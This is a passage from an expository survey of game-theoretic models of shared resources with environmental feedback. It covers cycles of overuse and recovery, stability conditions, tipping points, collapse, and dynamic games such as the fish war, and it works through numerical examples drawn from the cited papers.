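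### Why one model ignores speed

Weitz and colleagues found that speed has no effect on stability because the stock in their model does not correct itself at the equilibrium. Only the share of cooperators, x, determines whether the stock grows or shrinks, so when x is at its equilibrium value, the stock stays constant at any level. A stock that is slightly too high has no tendency to come down, so d = 0. The speed ε then appears only in c, so it changes the stiffness of the spring, and therefore the pace of the cycle, but not the friction.

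Tilman and colleagues connect the two models by imagining an environment made of many pieces, each of which switches between a good and a bad state when the share of cooperators passes a threshold. If all the pieces have the same threshold, the result is the model of Weitz and colleagues. If the thresholds differ, the stock has an equilibrium level for each share of cooperators and returns to that level after a disturbance.

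The critical speed ε is about 0.95 with the payoffs of the worked example and thresholds spread evenly over a range of 0.3 around one half. In simulations, the system settles when ε = 2 and cycles when ε = 0.5. Shrinking the range to 0.03 raises the critical ε to nearly 10. When the range is zero, no value of ε is large enough to stop the cycle.

Speed should matter for most real stocks, because identical thresholds are a special case. The least realistic part of the earlier result is that speed makes no difference, but its condition on the payoffs still applies.

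### The ordinary fishery never cycles

Tilman and colleagues show that the standard economic model of a fishery never produces a lasting cycle of overuse and recovery, at any speed.

A numerical example shows why, using values from an extended version of the model. Fish sell for 10, and each unit of effort costs 5 and catches half a fish for every unit of stock. A crew therefore breaks even when the stock is 1. The stock settles at 2 if all crews fish lightly and at about 0.36 if all fish hard. At a stock of 2, each unit of effort earns a profit of 5, and at 0.36 it loses about 3.2.

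These figures depend on the number of fish, not on what the other crews are doing at that moment. The first crew to fish harder on a full stock therefore gains as much from the change as the last, and the same is true of cutting back on a depleted stock. Since leading and following bring equal gains, a = 0. Fish stocks correct themselves, so d is positive and the swings always shrink.

The swings may shrink slowly. With these numbers and ε = 0.1, each swing takes about 96 units of strategy time and is about a third smaller than the last. A few decades of records from such a fishery could easily look like a lasting cycle.

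A lasting cycle in the model requires something that raises a strategy's payoff as the strategy becomes more common. A market price that falls when the total catch rises does the opposite. As more crews hold back, the catch shrinks and the price goes up, which makes heavy fishing more tempting. This feedback adds damping, and Tilman and colleagues find no cycles in that version.

Shared skill does work. Suppose crews that fish lightly tell one another where the fish are. In the extended version of the model, their catch per unit of effort rises by up to 22 percent as their way of fishing becomes universal, and that of heavy-fishing crews rises by up to 5 percent in the same way. The equilibrium then becomes unstable when ε is below about 1.5, and their simulation at 1.3 shows a limit cycle. (The threshold is higher than in the pollution example because ε here multiplies the slow natural growth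 of the fish.)

Social pressure has a similar effect, unless it is too strong. In a model of forest clearing by Sigdel, Anand and Bauch, which Tilman and his co-authors reanalyse, people gain from holding the majority's opinion about conservation. A stronger norm raises both incentives to follow and lowers both incentives to lead. With a conservation value of 0.75 and logging at half the forest's regrowth rate, a norm of strength 0.2 produces cycles if opinions change more than 7.5 times as fast as the forest regrows. Above a strength of 0.25, nobody gains by being the first to change their opinion, and the cycles stop because either majority is stable.

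Plants may meet the condition without any norms. Legumes do well in nitrogen-poor soil because bacteria in their roots supply nitrogen, some of which leaks out and helps grasses. Tilman and his co-authors expect this pair to be prone to cycles, since it is usually harder for a species to get established than to spread afterwards. They base this prediction on general ecology and do not test it against field data.

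### Late information

A slow stock begins to respond at once but changes gradually, whereas with a delay agents respond fully to the stock as it was some time ago.

The spring equation shows why it is dangerous for agents to act on an old stock count. Suppose the count is τ units of time old. When τ is short, the old value is about v − τ(dv/dt), and dv/dt contains the term cu. Putting this into the equation for the strategies adds bcτ to a. Every delay therefore pushes the swings to grow, in proportion to its length. In the mirror-image game, where friction is zero, any delay makes the neutral orbits widen.

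A delay can destabilize even the ordinary fishery. With the numbers above, about 1.9 units of strategy time is enough to cancel the friction. At ε = 0.1, that is only about 2 percent of the length of one swing.

### Random switching and ways of copying

Agents copy successful strategies, but some also change strategy at random, through genetic mutation or by experimenting. Gong and colleagues add this to the model of Weitz and colleagues by letting agents switch in each direction at a rate μ. Random switching reduces the number of cooperators when they are in the majority and increases it when they are in the minority. In the case they study most closely, where cooperators restore the stock as fast as defectors deplete it, random switching subtracts 2μ from a.

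In one example, the incentives are 0.5 to lead overuse, 1 to follow it, 0.2 to lead restraint and 3 to follow it. Without random switching, the cycle widens forever. When the rate of random switching is between 0 and about 0.154, the system has a stable limit cycle, which is large at a rate of 0.005 and tiny at 0.154. Above that rate, the system settles. For a class of payoffs with a certain symmetry, there is provably exactly one such cycle, and nearly all paths approach it.

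Mutation rates in biology are far below these thresholds. Gong and his co-authors mention 1 in 400 per site as an extreme value. In microbes, then, mutation is more likely to keep a cycle away from the edges of the square than to stop it. People may experiment often enough to settle the system, but the model does not specify how often they do.

Whether a cycle lasts also depends on how agents copy one another. Under replicator dynamics, agents switch four times as fast when the payoff gap is 8 as when it is 2. Under many other rules, the switching rate levels off as the gap grows, because the probability of switching can't exceed 1. *General non-linear imitation leads to limit cycles in eco-evolutionary dynamics* proves that replacing replicator dynamics with such a rule doesn't change the equilibrium or its local stability. This is because payoff gaps are small near the equilibrium, and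 almost any smooth rule responds in proportion to small gaps.

Far from the equilibrium, levelling off can stop a cycle from widening all the way to the edges. In one of the paper's examples, the incentives to follow are 8 and 1, with a product of 8, and the incentives to lead are 3 and 2, with a product of 6. Because the product for following is larger, the replicator equation drives the system outward to the edges. A standard S-shaped rule of intensity 1 gives the gap of 8 hardly more weight than the gap of 3, so the products become about 0.46 for following and 0.69 for leading. Paths now move away from both the edges and the equilibrium, and the system approaches a limit cycle. With other payoffs, the same kind of rule creates an unstable loop, so that small disturbances die out but large ones grow.

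### Noise

Random fluctuations in the available resource can add damping, even to a widening cycle. In the example from Chen and colleagues where mutual defection is worth 2, with θ = 2 and a selection strength of 0.1, the equilibrium becomes stable when the standard deviation of the fluctuations exceeds about 0.754. At that selection strength, payoffs have only a weak effect on reproduction.

Just below this value, the system has a stable limit cycle, which expands rapidly as the noise weakens and soon merges with the edges of the square. With θ = 0.9, the system jumps abruptly from a cycle along the edges to a stable equilibrium.

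This is a very large amount of noise for a stock that runs from 0 to 1. Near the equilibrium, the available resource would be negative or larger than a full stock about half the time, which the model allows but is impossible in a real fishery. The threshold falls as selection gets stronger, though the formula was derived for weak selection. In the simulations, which had 40,000 individuals, more noise produced smaller swings, consistent with the direction of the effect in the formula. Ordinary weather is unlikely to stop a cycle in cases like this one, where the payoffs strongly favour it.

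Wang, Li and Liu (2025), in *Stochastic fluctuations in an eco-evolutionary game dynamics with environmental feedbacks*, study a related model in which payoffs fall as the population grows. Chance births and deaths keep the population fluctuating around a stable equilibrium, with a constant variance proportional to the population the environment can support. If that population is a hundred times larger, the fluctuations are ten times smaller relative to it. In a system that spirals toward equilibrium, these chance events can keep restarting the swings, so irregular waves in a small population do not prove that it has a limit cycle.

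### Who meets whom

The models so far assume that any agent can meet any other at random. On a network, agents meet only their neighbours, and the effect on the cycle depends on whether they also share one stock.

The network may change little if every agent has the same number of neighbours. Wang, Chen and Szolnoki (2025) study this case in *Coevolutionary dynamics of feedback-evolving games in structured populations*. The mirror-image game keeps its neutral orbits whatever the number of neighbours. The network adds a term to the cooperators' advantage, but the whole advantage, including this term, is still multiplied by 1 − 2n. This factor is zero at the equilibrium, where n = 1/2, so extra cooperators still have no effect on their own growth there.

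Cycles die out more easily when each connection or place has its own resource stock. In *Evolutionary games on networks with negative edge-based environmental feedback*, Betz, Fu and Masuda (2026) model every link between two agents as either rich or depleted. Their model can oscillate in a well-mixed population, but on sparse networks, where agents have few neighbours, the oscillations can disappear and leave a stable intermediate level of cooperation.

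Chen, Guan and Wu (2025), in *Coevolutionary game dynamics with localized environmental resource feedback*, find that the speed of resource change and the spatial arrangement of agents together affect whether a cycle lasts. They place 160,000 agents on a square grid, each with a patch of resource that it shares with its four neighbours. With θ = 2, the whole system oscillates when each update changes the resource by a factor of 0.005, but settles when the factor is 0.016 or 0.04. As it settles, cooperators and defectors form clusters that keep moving and changing shape, so local conditions can keep changing while the average stays nearly constant. The same may be true of fish stocks or groundwater when the national figure is steady.

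### Changing payoffs or changing response times

A regulator who wants to stop a cycle can change either side of the comparison between a and d. Paying people to hold back changes a, and making agents respond faster or slower changes the speed ratio ε, which sets d.

A payment of u to everyone who holds back, whatever the state of the stock, moves the equilibrium in the pollution example to x = n = √((1 + u)/3). At u = 1/3, this equals 2/3, where 2 − 3n is zero. With a payment of 1/3 or more, the system therefore settles however fast or slowly the stock changes, and the stock ends up higher than it would without the payment. If the stock already changes fairly quickly, a smaller payment is enough, such as 0.08 at ε = 0.05.

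In other games, the same policy can backfire. Gong and colleagues find that a flat payment of this kind can stabilise the interior equilibrium only if following rather than leading makes a bigger difference to the reward for restraint than to the reward for overuse. The payment raises the equilibrium stock, and a richer stock gives more weight to the incentives for overuse. If those incentives strongly favour followers, the payment can make the equilibrium less stable.

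One of the paper's examples has incentives of 3 to lead restraint, 2 to follow it, 1 to lead overuse and 4 to follow it, with random switching at a rate of 0.15. According to the stability formula, this system settles with the stock half full when there is no payment. A payment above 0.25 makes that equilibrium unstable, and in the paper's simulation with a payment of 1.8, the system does not settle there. The instability ends only when the payment exceeds 2.5, which fills the stock completely. A regulator who starts with a small payment and raises it cautiously would therefore create the cycle before reaching that level.

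In some cases, slowing the agents' responses is a cheaper way to stop a cycle. Regulators can rarely make fish breed faster, but ε is a ratio, so slowing the agents also raises it. If ε is 0.03 in the pollution example, the regulator can stop the cycle by cutting the rate at which agents switch strategies to less than about 46 percent of its present value. A payment of about 0.17 would also stop the cycle, and it would raise the equilibrium stock from 0.577 to about 0.62, while slower switching would leave that stock unchanged. If the stock does not correct itself, as in the model of Weitz and colleagues, slower switching slows the cycle without stopping it.

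Slowing the agents is also different from delaying their information. Staggered licences, which let only a few crews change their gear in any month, reduce the rate of switching while each crew still acts on current fish counts. If the counts come out late, crews can still switch as fast as before, but they act on old numbers, which can start a cycle even in the ordinary fishery.

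## Collapse and dependence on the starting point

The cycles described so far depend on a reversing feedback, in which a shrinking stock makes restraint more rewarding than overuse. In a reinforcing feedback, a shrinking stock makes overuse more attractive, which depletes the stock further. A growing stock likewise makes restraint more attractive and so keeps growing.

A fishery can have either kind. If the stock halves, a crew catches half as many fish for the same effort, which normally makes heavy fishing less profitable. But scarce fish may fetch a higher price, and if the price more than doubles, the crew earns more from a depleted fishing ground than from a full one.

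Chen, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Cooperation Dynamics with Environmental Feedback*, study a model simple enough to show the consequence in one line. The environment responds instantly, so the stock n always equals the share of cooperators x. Suppose that holding back earns 1 more than overuse when the stock is full and 1 less when it is empty. At stock level x, the advantage of holding back is x − (1 − x), and the replicator equation becomes

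dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2x − 1).

If more than half the population holds back at the start, everyone eventually does. If less than half does, nobody does in the end.

When the stock takes time to respond, the outcome depends on both x and n, and the dividing point becomes a line across the square. In the spring equation from the previous section, a reinforcing feedback makes b negative. In the model of Weitz and colleagues, where d = 0, the stiffness bc is then negative too, so paths move away from the interior equilibrium without circling it, except those that start exactly on the dividing line.

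### Sixteen pairs of games

Ito and Yamamichi (2024), in *A complete classification of evolutionary games with environmental feedback*, work out what happens in the model of Weitz and colleagues for every combination of incentives. They sort payoff tables into four types, according to which choice earns more:

| Game | If the other holds back | If the other overuses | Result with a fixed stock |
|---|---|---|---|
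| **Prisoner's dilemma** | overuse | overuse | everyone overuses |
| **Chicken** | overuse | hold back | a stable mixture |
| **Stag hunt** | hold back | overuse | whichever choice starts above a threshold wins |
| **Trivial** | hold back | hold back | everyone holds back |

The hawks and doves in the first section play Chicken. The stag hunt is a coordination game, in which each player does best by matching the others. It is named after hunters who can catch a stag only together, so a hunter whose companions have left does better to chase a hare.

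Any of the four games can apply when the stock is empty, and any of the four when it is full, which gives sixteen pairs. In the table below, "saved" means that the stock settles above zero. Where a cell lists several outcomes, which one occurs depends on the sizes of the payoffs and the restoration rate θ.

| Empty stock ↓ / Full stock → | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt | Trivial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
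| **Prisoner's dilemma** | collapse | collapse or bistable | bistable | bistable |
| **Stag hunt** | collapse | collapse or bistable | bistable | bistable |
| **Chicken** | collapse or saved | collapse, saved or bistable | saved or bistable | saved or bistable |
| **Trivial** | cycle or saved | saved | saved | saved |

Most of this follows from the stability of two corners of the square. The corner where everyone defects and the stock is empty is stable if a lone cooperator would earn less than the defectors, which is true in the top two rows. The corner where everyone cooperates and the stock is full is stable if a lone defector would earn less than the cooperators, which is true in the last two columns. In the four cells where both conditions hold, each corner attracts the paths that start near it, so the system is always bistable.

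Nine of the sixteen pairs can be bistable, but none of those nine has a prisoner's dilemma when the stock is full. Weitz and colleagues always assumed a prisoner's dilemma at full stock, so they found no bistability. *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks* had already reported a bistable case in a model where the stock corrects itself. In that case, the population ends either in full restraint or in a stable mixture of both strategies.

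Endless cycles occur mainly in the bottom left cell, which contains the mirror-image game. They can also be one of two possible outcomes when one game is Chicken and the other is a stag hunt, but only as neutral orbits, which require the payoffs to balance exactly.

Ito and Yamamichi argue that when the stock is full, Chicken is often a more realistic game than the prisoner's dilemma, since some people would not fish as hard as they could even in very rich waters. If they are right, outcomes may depend on the starting point more often than the models of the last two sections suggest.

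### Two villages with the same rules

One of Ito and Yamamichi's examples has a stag hunt when the stock is empty (R = 8, S = 1, T = 7, P = 4) and Chicken when it is full (R = 5, S = 4, T = 6, P = 1). Cooperators restore the stock at rate θ = 2, and ε = 1. The advantage of holding back is

(1 − n)[x − 3(1 − x)] + n[−x + 3(1 − x)] = (1 − 2n)(4x − 3).

The stock grows when more than a third of the population holds back. When fewer than three quarters hold back, restraint spreads if the stock is above one half and declines if it is below.

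Suppose half the people in each of two villages hold back. The first village has a stock of 0.4 and the second has a stock of 0.2.

1. Both stocks are below one half, so overuse pays better and restraint declines in both villages. Both stocks still grow, because more than a third of the people are holding back.
2. In the first village, the stock reaches one half when about 48 percent still hold back. Restraint now pays better and starts to spread.
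3. The first village ends with a full stock and three quarters of its people holding back.
4. In the second village, the share holding back falls to one third when the stock has reached only about 0.24. From then on the stock shrinks, which makes overuse more attractive, and the village ends with no cooperators and no stock.

The equations for this example can be integrated in the same way as those of the mirror-image game, which gives the exact position of the dividing line:

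| Share holding back at the start | Stock needed to avoid collapse |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.74 |
| 50 percent | 0.32 |
| 70 percent | 0.05 |
| 75 percent or more | any stock above zero |

A village on the wrong side of the line can therefore recover either by rebuilding the stock, for instance by bringing in young fish, or by persuading enough people to hold back while the stock is still low. If only a tenth of people hold back, the village would have to restore the stock to almost three quarters of its maximum before restraint could sustain itself.

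The outcome also depends on how well restraint restores the stock. Ito and Yamamichi keep the same payoffs but lower θ from 2 to 0.2, so that the stock grows only when more than five sixths of the population hold back. Villages that start with more than three quarters holding back now cycle on neutral orbits or rest at their centre. All those that start with fewer collapse, however large their stock. Raising the reward for mutual restraint at an empty stock from 8 to 10 replaces the orbits with a stable equilibrium at a stock of about 0.86, although a village with too few cooperators still collapses. If they instead raise the temptation to overuse a full stock from 6 to 10, the system collapses from every starting point except the rest points.

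### A recovery that ends in collapse

The stock can also collapse after it has almost completely recovered. This happens in a case that Weitz and colleagues analyse, where the game is a stag hunt when the stock is empty and a prisoner's dilemma when it is full. They prove that the only stable rest point has no cooperators and no stock, and their simulations end there from widely spread starting points.

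In a numerical example, the game is the usual prisoner's dilemma (R = 3, S = 0, T = 5, P = 1) when the stock is full and a stag hunt (R = 5, S = 0, T = 3, P = 1) when it is empty. The advantage of holding back is then 3x − 1 − 4nx. The example sets θ = 1 and ε = 0.1 and starts with a stock of only 0.1 but 90 percent of the population holding back.

At first, restraint has the higher payoff because most people are already holding back, and the stock recovers. Once the stock passes one half, overuse has the higher payoff, but by then defectors are so rare that they take a long time to spread. The stock reaches about 0.9 after roughly 45 units of strategy time. Cooperation then breaks down within a few units, and the defectors deplete the stock again.

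Scarcity does not now bring the cooperators back, as it would in the mirror-image game, because when the stock is empty, restraint gives the higher payoff only if at least a third of the population already practises it. Someone observing the recovery would have no reason to expect this, since the threshold matters only when the stock is low again.

Weitz and colleagues conclude that if the game is a prisoner's dilemma when the stock is full, collapse can be avoided only if a player among defectors does better by holding back when the stock is empty. Meeting this condition means moving from the top two rows of the table to the bottom two.

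Even that may not be enough. In one of their simulations, the game with an empty stock is Chicken and settles with three quarters of players holding back. With θ = 0.2, the stock needs five sixths to hold back before it can recover, so it disappears even though most players do. Raising the lone cooperator's payoff from 4 to 9 increases the share holding back at an empty stock to eight ninths, which is enough for recovery. The system then settles at a stock of about 0.21 with five sixths holding back, a smaller share than the eight ninths that would hold back if the stock were kept empty.

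### How a cycle ends in extinction

Collapse is also possible under a reversing feedback. A heteroclinic cycle brings the stock and the share of the rarer strategy ever closer to zero, where a finite population can lose its last cooperator. This can also happen in a single turn of a wide neutral orbit. On the mirror-image orbit where the share of cooperators falls to 0.00006, a village of 1,000 people would have an average of 0.06 cooperators at the lowest point.

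In games such as rock-paper-scissors, how long strategies coexist depends on the population size N and the type of dynamics. According to *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025), the average time until a strategy disappears typically grows like log N when a heteroclinic cycle is attracting, like N when orbits are neutral, and exponentially with N when the equilibrium is stable. Increasing the population from a thousand to a million would therefore only about double the time in the first case, but would multiply it by a thousand in the second.

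The logarithm arises because the rounds lengthen. The time spent near a corner is proportional to the logarithm of how rare the losing strategy has become. A strategy disappears when its share falls to around 1/N, so the last round lasts about log N, and the earlier rounds are much shorter.

Neutral orbits last longer because it takes many small random steps to move the system outward. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) finds that in a finite population these steps drift, on average, towards the heteroclinic cycle. The same drift can occur around an equilibrium that is stable in theory if the population is smaller than a critical size.

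The logarithmic rule has exceptions. *Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games* (2014) reports a model with heteroclinic cycles in which the average time to extinction grows linearly with N. All these results concern competing strategies without a resource stock, so they are a better guide to how population size affects extinction time than to how many years a fishery has before it collapses.

Simulations often include rules that prevent extinction. In their study of randomly fluctuating resources, Chen and colleagues add one individual with the missing strategy whenever everyone uses the same one. They also keep the stock between 10⁻⁷ and 1 − 10⁻⁷, because their step-by-step calculation would otherwise get stuck at 0 or 1.

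The first rule is reasonable for many human groups, since newcomers arrive and people try new things. The lower limit on the stock is harder to defend as a description of nature. For a fishing ground that could hold 100 million fish, it means that at least ten will always survive and breed. In the model, a new cooperator can restart the cycle only if some stock remains.

Without such rules, a simulation may still oscillate until it is stopped, but Lin and Weitz point out that no finite run can show that the oscillations would last forever.

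### Stocks with a minimum viable size

Many stocks fail well before they reach zero. Fish that are too sparse may not find mates, and a small herd may be unable to defend its young. A stock's minimum viable size is the smallest size at which it can still replace its losses.

Suppose a stock of size n grows at the rate (1 − n)(n − 0.2) per fish without fishing, so that it shrinks whenever n is below 0.2. If crews catch a fraction q of the fish per unit of time, the stock grows only while (1 − n)(n − 0.2) is greater than q. At q = 0.12, it grows only when n is between 0.4 and 0.8. A stock that starts above 0.4 settles at 0.8, but one that starts below 0.4 dies out. The value 0.4 is a tipping point, a level near which a small difference leads to very different outcomes.

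| Fraction caught, q | Healthy stock | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| above 0.16 | none | none |

As fishing increases from 0.12 to 0.15, the healthy stock falls by an eighth, but its distance to the tipping point halves. An annual count of fish would show the decline but not the much greater danger from one bad year. Above 0.16, the stock dies out from any starting level.

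If crews go slightly above 0.16 and the stock has dropped to 0.3 by the time they react, returning to the old rate of 0.12 is not enough for the stock to recover. They have to cut the catch below 0.07. Once the stock is under 0.2, even a complete ban cannot prevent collapse.

A minimum viable size also makes cycles more dangerous. Some neutral orbits of the mirror-image game take the stock down to 0.27 and others to 0.13. With a minimum of 0.2, a stock that fell to 0.13 would keep shrinking even after scarcity had led everyone to hold back.

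Reversing a collapse can also require several groups to act at once. Vahmian and Paarporn model one population that restores a shared resource and several others whose leaders each choose how much to extract. Suppose the first population can restore 2 units and three others extract 1.5 each. If one of the three stops, the other two still extract 3 units, so the resource stays depleted and the group that stopped gains nothing. Collapse is therefore a Nash equilibrium. If two stopped together, the third would extract only 1.5 units, less than the 2 restored, and the resource could last if the first population's incentives for restraint were strong enough.

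## Players who foresee their effect on the resource

In the models so far, agents switch to whichever strategy has the higher payoff at the moment. The cycles may come from this shortsightedness. Crews who knew that a full stock was about to shrink might harvest less before the decline began, which might prevent the cycle.

The objection is weaker for a large population. One crew among ten thousand barely changes the stock, so it loses almost nothing by ignoring its own effect. If it can also change its behaviour freely, it doesn't need to prepare for next year's payoffs, because it can respond to them next year. Foresight matters most when a few players each take a large part of the catch, as when two countries' fleets fish the same sea.

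### Stochastic games and Markov perfect equilibrium

The standard model for such players is the stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. In a stochastic game, the players' actions help decide the next state, and each state has its own payoffs. The example in the first section had two states, but a fishery has one for every possible stock. Players add up their payoffs over time, but a payoff next year counts β times as much as the same payoff now. The discount factor β is 0 for a player who ignores the future and close to 1 for a very patient one.

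A Markov strategy is a plan that depends only on the current state. For a fishery, it sets a catch for every possible stock level. A Markov perfect equilibrium is a set of Markov strategies in which no player can gain by being the only one to change strategy, whatever the starting stock. This must hold even at stock levels the players never expect to see, which rules out empty threats.

In some stochastic games, foresighted players can repeat the same actions forever. Amir's *Stochastic Games in Economics and Related Fields* gives conditions for this, mainly that the stock adds the same amount to a player's payoff whatever the players do, and that the next stock depends only on current actions. Coupled games usually meet neither condition, because the stock affects which action has the higher payoff and part of the stock carries over from year to year.

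### The fish war

Levhari and Mirman (1980), in *The Great Fish War*, solved a case in which two countries fish the same stock. Let n be the stock at the start of a year. After both countries have fished, the remaining fish breed, and the next stock is

next n = (what is left)^α, with α between 0 and 1.

Without fishing, the stock settles at 1. Each country's payoff in a year is the logarithm of its own catch, so halving a catch always lowers the payoff by the same amount, and a catch of zero gives a payoff of minus infinity.

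The equilibrium takes four steps to find:

1. Guess that the future is worth A log n + B to a country when the stock is n.
2. If both countries always take fixed shares, a stock that is 1 percent larger raises this year's catch by 1 percent and next year's stock by α percent. So A = 1 + αβA, which gives A = 1/(1 − αβ).
3. Suppose the other country takes a share s. The best catch c maximises log c + αβA log[(1 − s)n − c], and the answer is c = (1 − αβ)(1 − s)n.
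4. If both countries do this, s = (1 − αβ)(1 − s), so each takes the share s = (1 − αβ)/(2 − αβ).

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.9, 1 − αβ is 0.55, so a sole owner would take 55 percent of the stock. Each of two rivals takes 55 percent of what the other leaves, which comes to about 35.5 percent of the stock. Together they leave 29 percent, whereas joint management would leave 45 percent.

| Year | Stock, rivals | Catch per country, rivals | Stock, joint management | Catch per country, joint management |
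|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.355 | 1.00 | 0.275 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.191 | 0.67 | 0.184 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.140 | 0.55 | 0.151 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.120 | 0.50 | 0.137 |
| Long run | 0.29 | 0.103 | 0.45 | 0.124 |

The rivals catch more for two years and less in every year after that. Over the whole future, the rivalry harms each country as much as a 10 percent cut in every catch would.

Neither stock oscillates. Under the growth rule, the logarithm of next year's stock is α times the logarithm of this year's, plus a constant. With α = 0.5, the gap between the logarithm of the stock and its long-run value halves every year, so it never changes sign.

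Foresight leaves more fish in the sea. With β = 0, each country would take half the stock and leave nothing. But patience alone cannot prevent overuse. As β approaches 1, the rivals leave a third of the stock, whereas joint managers would leave half. More rivals leave even less, and ten countries with β = 0.9 would leave less than 8 percent. These results assume that no newcomers arrive. Akao and Sorger (2012), in *On the sustainability of a common property resource*, point out that Hardin's story fits a resource open to everyone, where people keep entering as long as they can make a profit.

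A less patient rival takes more, which leads the other country to take less. If one country has β = 0.9 and the other 0.5, Amir's formula implies that the patient country takes 23 percent of the stock and the impatient one takes 57 percent.

### Why the rivals overfish

A country that leaves a fish in the sea knows that its rival will take 35.5 percent of any extra stock next year, so part of the reward for holding back goes to the rival. *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction* (Amir and Nannerup, 2000) tests this explanation by having both countries commit at the start to a full schedule of future catches. The rival's catch then no longer rises with the stock, so each country gains the full benefit of every fish it leaves. In equilibrium, each takes 27.5 percent, the same as under joint management.

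So the overuse happens because each country correctly predicts that its rival will respond to the stock. Amir and Nannerup suggest that a regulator could ask fishers for binding catch plans and punish those who break them. The result holds only if one country's catch doesn't affect the other's price and chance plays no part. Real fish stocks have bad years, when a plan fixed in advance could be disastrous.

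In another version, the stock grows by a fixed percentage, and its survival can depend on whether rivals or joint managers fish it. Suppose the fish left in the sea multiply by 1.15 each year and β is 0.9. Joint managers leave 90 percent of the fish, and the stock grows by 3.5 percent a year. Two rivals leave about 82 percent, and the stock shrinks by about 6 percent a year towards zero. The rivals foresee the whole decline, but neither can gain by changing only its own strategy.

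### Equilibria that leave too many fish

Players can also underuse a shared resource. Dutta and Sundaram (1993), in *The Tragedy of the Commons?*, analyse all the Markov perfect equilibria of games like the fish war. They find that the stock always behaves in a regular way and that the players always get less than the best possible payoffs. They also give an example in which the players leave more fish than joint managers would.

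The fish war with α = 0.5 and β = 0.9 can show how this happens. Suppose both countries follow a rule with a threshold at a stock of 0.55:

- Below 0.55, each takes 35.5 percent of the stock, as before.
- At 0.55 or above, they share equally whatever catch will bring the stock back to 0.55 next year. (Above about 0.9 they have to leave slightly more, but the stock still returns to 0.55.)

At the threshold, each country catches 0.124 a year. A country that cheats can catch 0.234 in one season, but the stock then falls below 0.55 and the rivalry begins. In the long run, cheating hurts the country as much as a 3 percent cut in every catch would, so neither country cheats.

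The threat also has to be credible. Just below the threshold, one country alone could restore the stock by cutting its catch to about 0.05 for a year. It would lose more than it gained, so both countries keep overfishing as the rule requires. With a threshold at the joint managers' level of 0.45, restoring the stock would be worthwhile, so the threat would not be credible. For these numbers, the rule works only with thresholds from about 0.54 to 0.58, all of which are too high to be efficient.

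This case has no cycle either, but the outcome now depends on the starting point. The same two countries end with a stock of 0.55 if they start above the threshold and 0.29 if they start below it.

Threats of this kind can also bring players close to the efficient outcome. *Markov-Perfect Equilibria in Differential Games* (Jaakkola and Wagener, 2026) applies them to climate change, where the stock is carbon in the atmosphere and each country's emissions depend only on that stock. Earlier work focused on an equilibrium in which countries emit less as carbon builds up. Each country then has a reason to emit more, because the others will respond by cutting back. In the best equilibria, countries hold emissions at net zero once carbon reaches a low target. If carbon rises above the target, all of them emit more and the climate drifts to a worse state, so no country wants to push carbon past the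 target. In a calibrated example, the best equilibrium closes 50 to 100 percent of the welfare gap between the usual equilibrium and the ideal outcome.

There are also bad equilibria in which every country emits heavily because the others do, and no country could stop the rise alone. *Markov Perfect Nash Equilibria in a Class of Resource Games* finds infinitely many equilibria for a productive shared resource. Some keep the stock near its efficient level for any length of time, though all lead to overuse. With enough players, fishing as hard as possible is also an equilibrium. Foresight alone therefore doesn't determine what happens to the stock, because players also need to expect the same equilibrium. *Sustainability as a dynamic game* cites a laboratory study of a shared resource in which the Markov perfect strategy was the most common choice.

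### Foresight with irregular paths

Players with foresight can still produce cycles in other games. Dutta and Sundaram (1990), in *How Different Can Strategic Models Be?*, add chaos to the possible outcomes. A chaotic path follows a fixed rule but never settles or repeats, and two paths that start close together soon diverge.

Akao and Sorger give a condition under which almost any path can be an equilibrium. If a rule that turns this period's stock into the next period's never multiplies the distance between two stocks by more than L, then some commons game has a Markov perfect equilibrium that follows the rule, for every discount factor up to 1/L².

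The chaotic rule "next n = 4n(1 − n)" has L = 4, so the theorem covers players with β up to 1/16. If a period is a year, such players are extremely impatient. People who discount by 10 percent a year have a β of 1/16 when a period lasts about 26 years.

The theorem also allows for payoffs that depend on the stock as well as on each player's own catch, and the proof works by constructing payoffs that produce the desired path. The theorem therefore shows that irregular paths are possible even when players have foresight, but not that any particular fishery is likely to have one. The proof starts from a similar result for a single decision-maker, so even a sole owner with the right preferences could choose a path that fluctuates forever.

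*Chaos and unpredictability with time inconsistent policy makers* (Battaglini, 2026) gives a stronger example, from politics. Two parties each have an even chance of governing in every period. The governing party chooses a policy, such as a polluting activity, that benefits its own supporters more than the other party's and adds to a stock that affects everyone. A planner who cared equally about both groups would move the stock steadily to a fixed level.

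The parties' expectations can instead create a cycle. Adding to the stock brings the governing party an immediate gain at a constant rate, but the future damage grows faster and faster. Suppose each party expects later governments to add more when the stock is low and cut back when it is high. These expected responses can exactly offset the rising damage, leaving the current government indifferent between many stock levels and therefore willing to behave as earlier governments expected.

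The resulting rule is hump-shaped. With the stock rescaled to s, it becomes next s = r·s(1 − s), where r can lie anywhere between 3 and 4. At r = 3.2 the stock alternates between two levels. At r = 4 it is chaotic, and a difference of one millionth in the starting level becomes large after about 20 periods.

These equilibria exist when the damage from the stock is large enough relative to the private benefit of the policy, and they do not require extreme impatience. The swings shrink to zero as the conflict between the parties disappears. But the same game also has steadier equilibria, and an indifferent government has no strong reason to follow the cycle. Battaglini argues that similar reasoning applies to a shared resource, where users disagree about how much each should take.

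### Threats that depend on memory

If players remember past catches, they can punish cheating itself instead of waiting for the stock to cross a threshold. Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, adds such memory to the fish war. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.9, the countries agree to take 27.5 percent of the stock each, and if either takes more, both return to 35.5 percent forever. A cheater's best choice is to take 40 percent in the first season, but cheating still leaves it as badly off as an 8 percent cut in that catch and every future one. With the same α, the threat is enough to sustain the efficient catches whenever β is above about 0.55.

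But once one country has cheated, both would gain by forgiving it and returning to the agreement. A country that expects forgiveness may cheat, so Cave also studies which agreements survive such renegotiation.

A shorter punishment can work if the game gets worse after cheating. In the example from Kleshnina and colleagues, cooperating costs 1, and two cooperators earn 0.8 each in the better game and 0.3 each in the worse one. Any defection moves the players to the worse game. Each player cooperates if both made the same choice in the last round, and defects otherwise.

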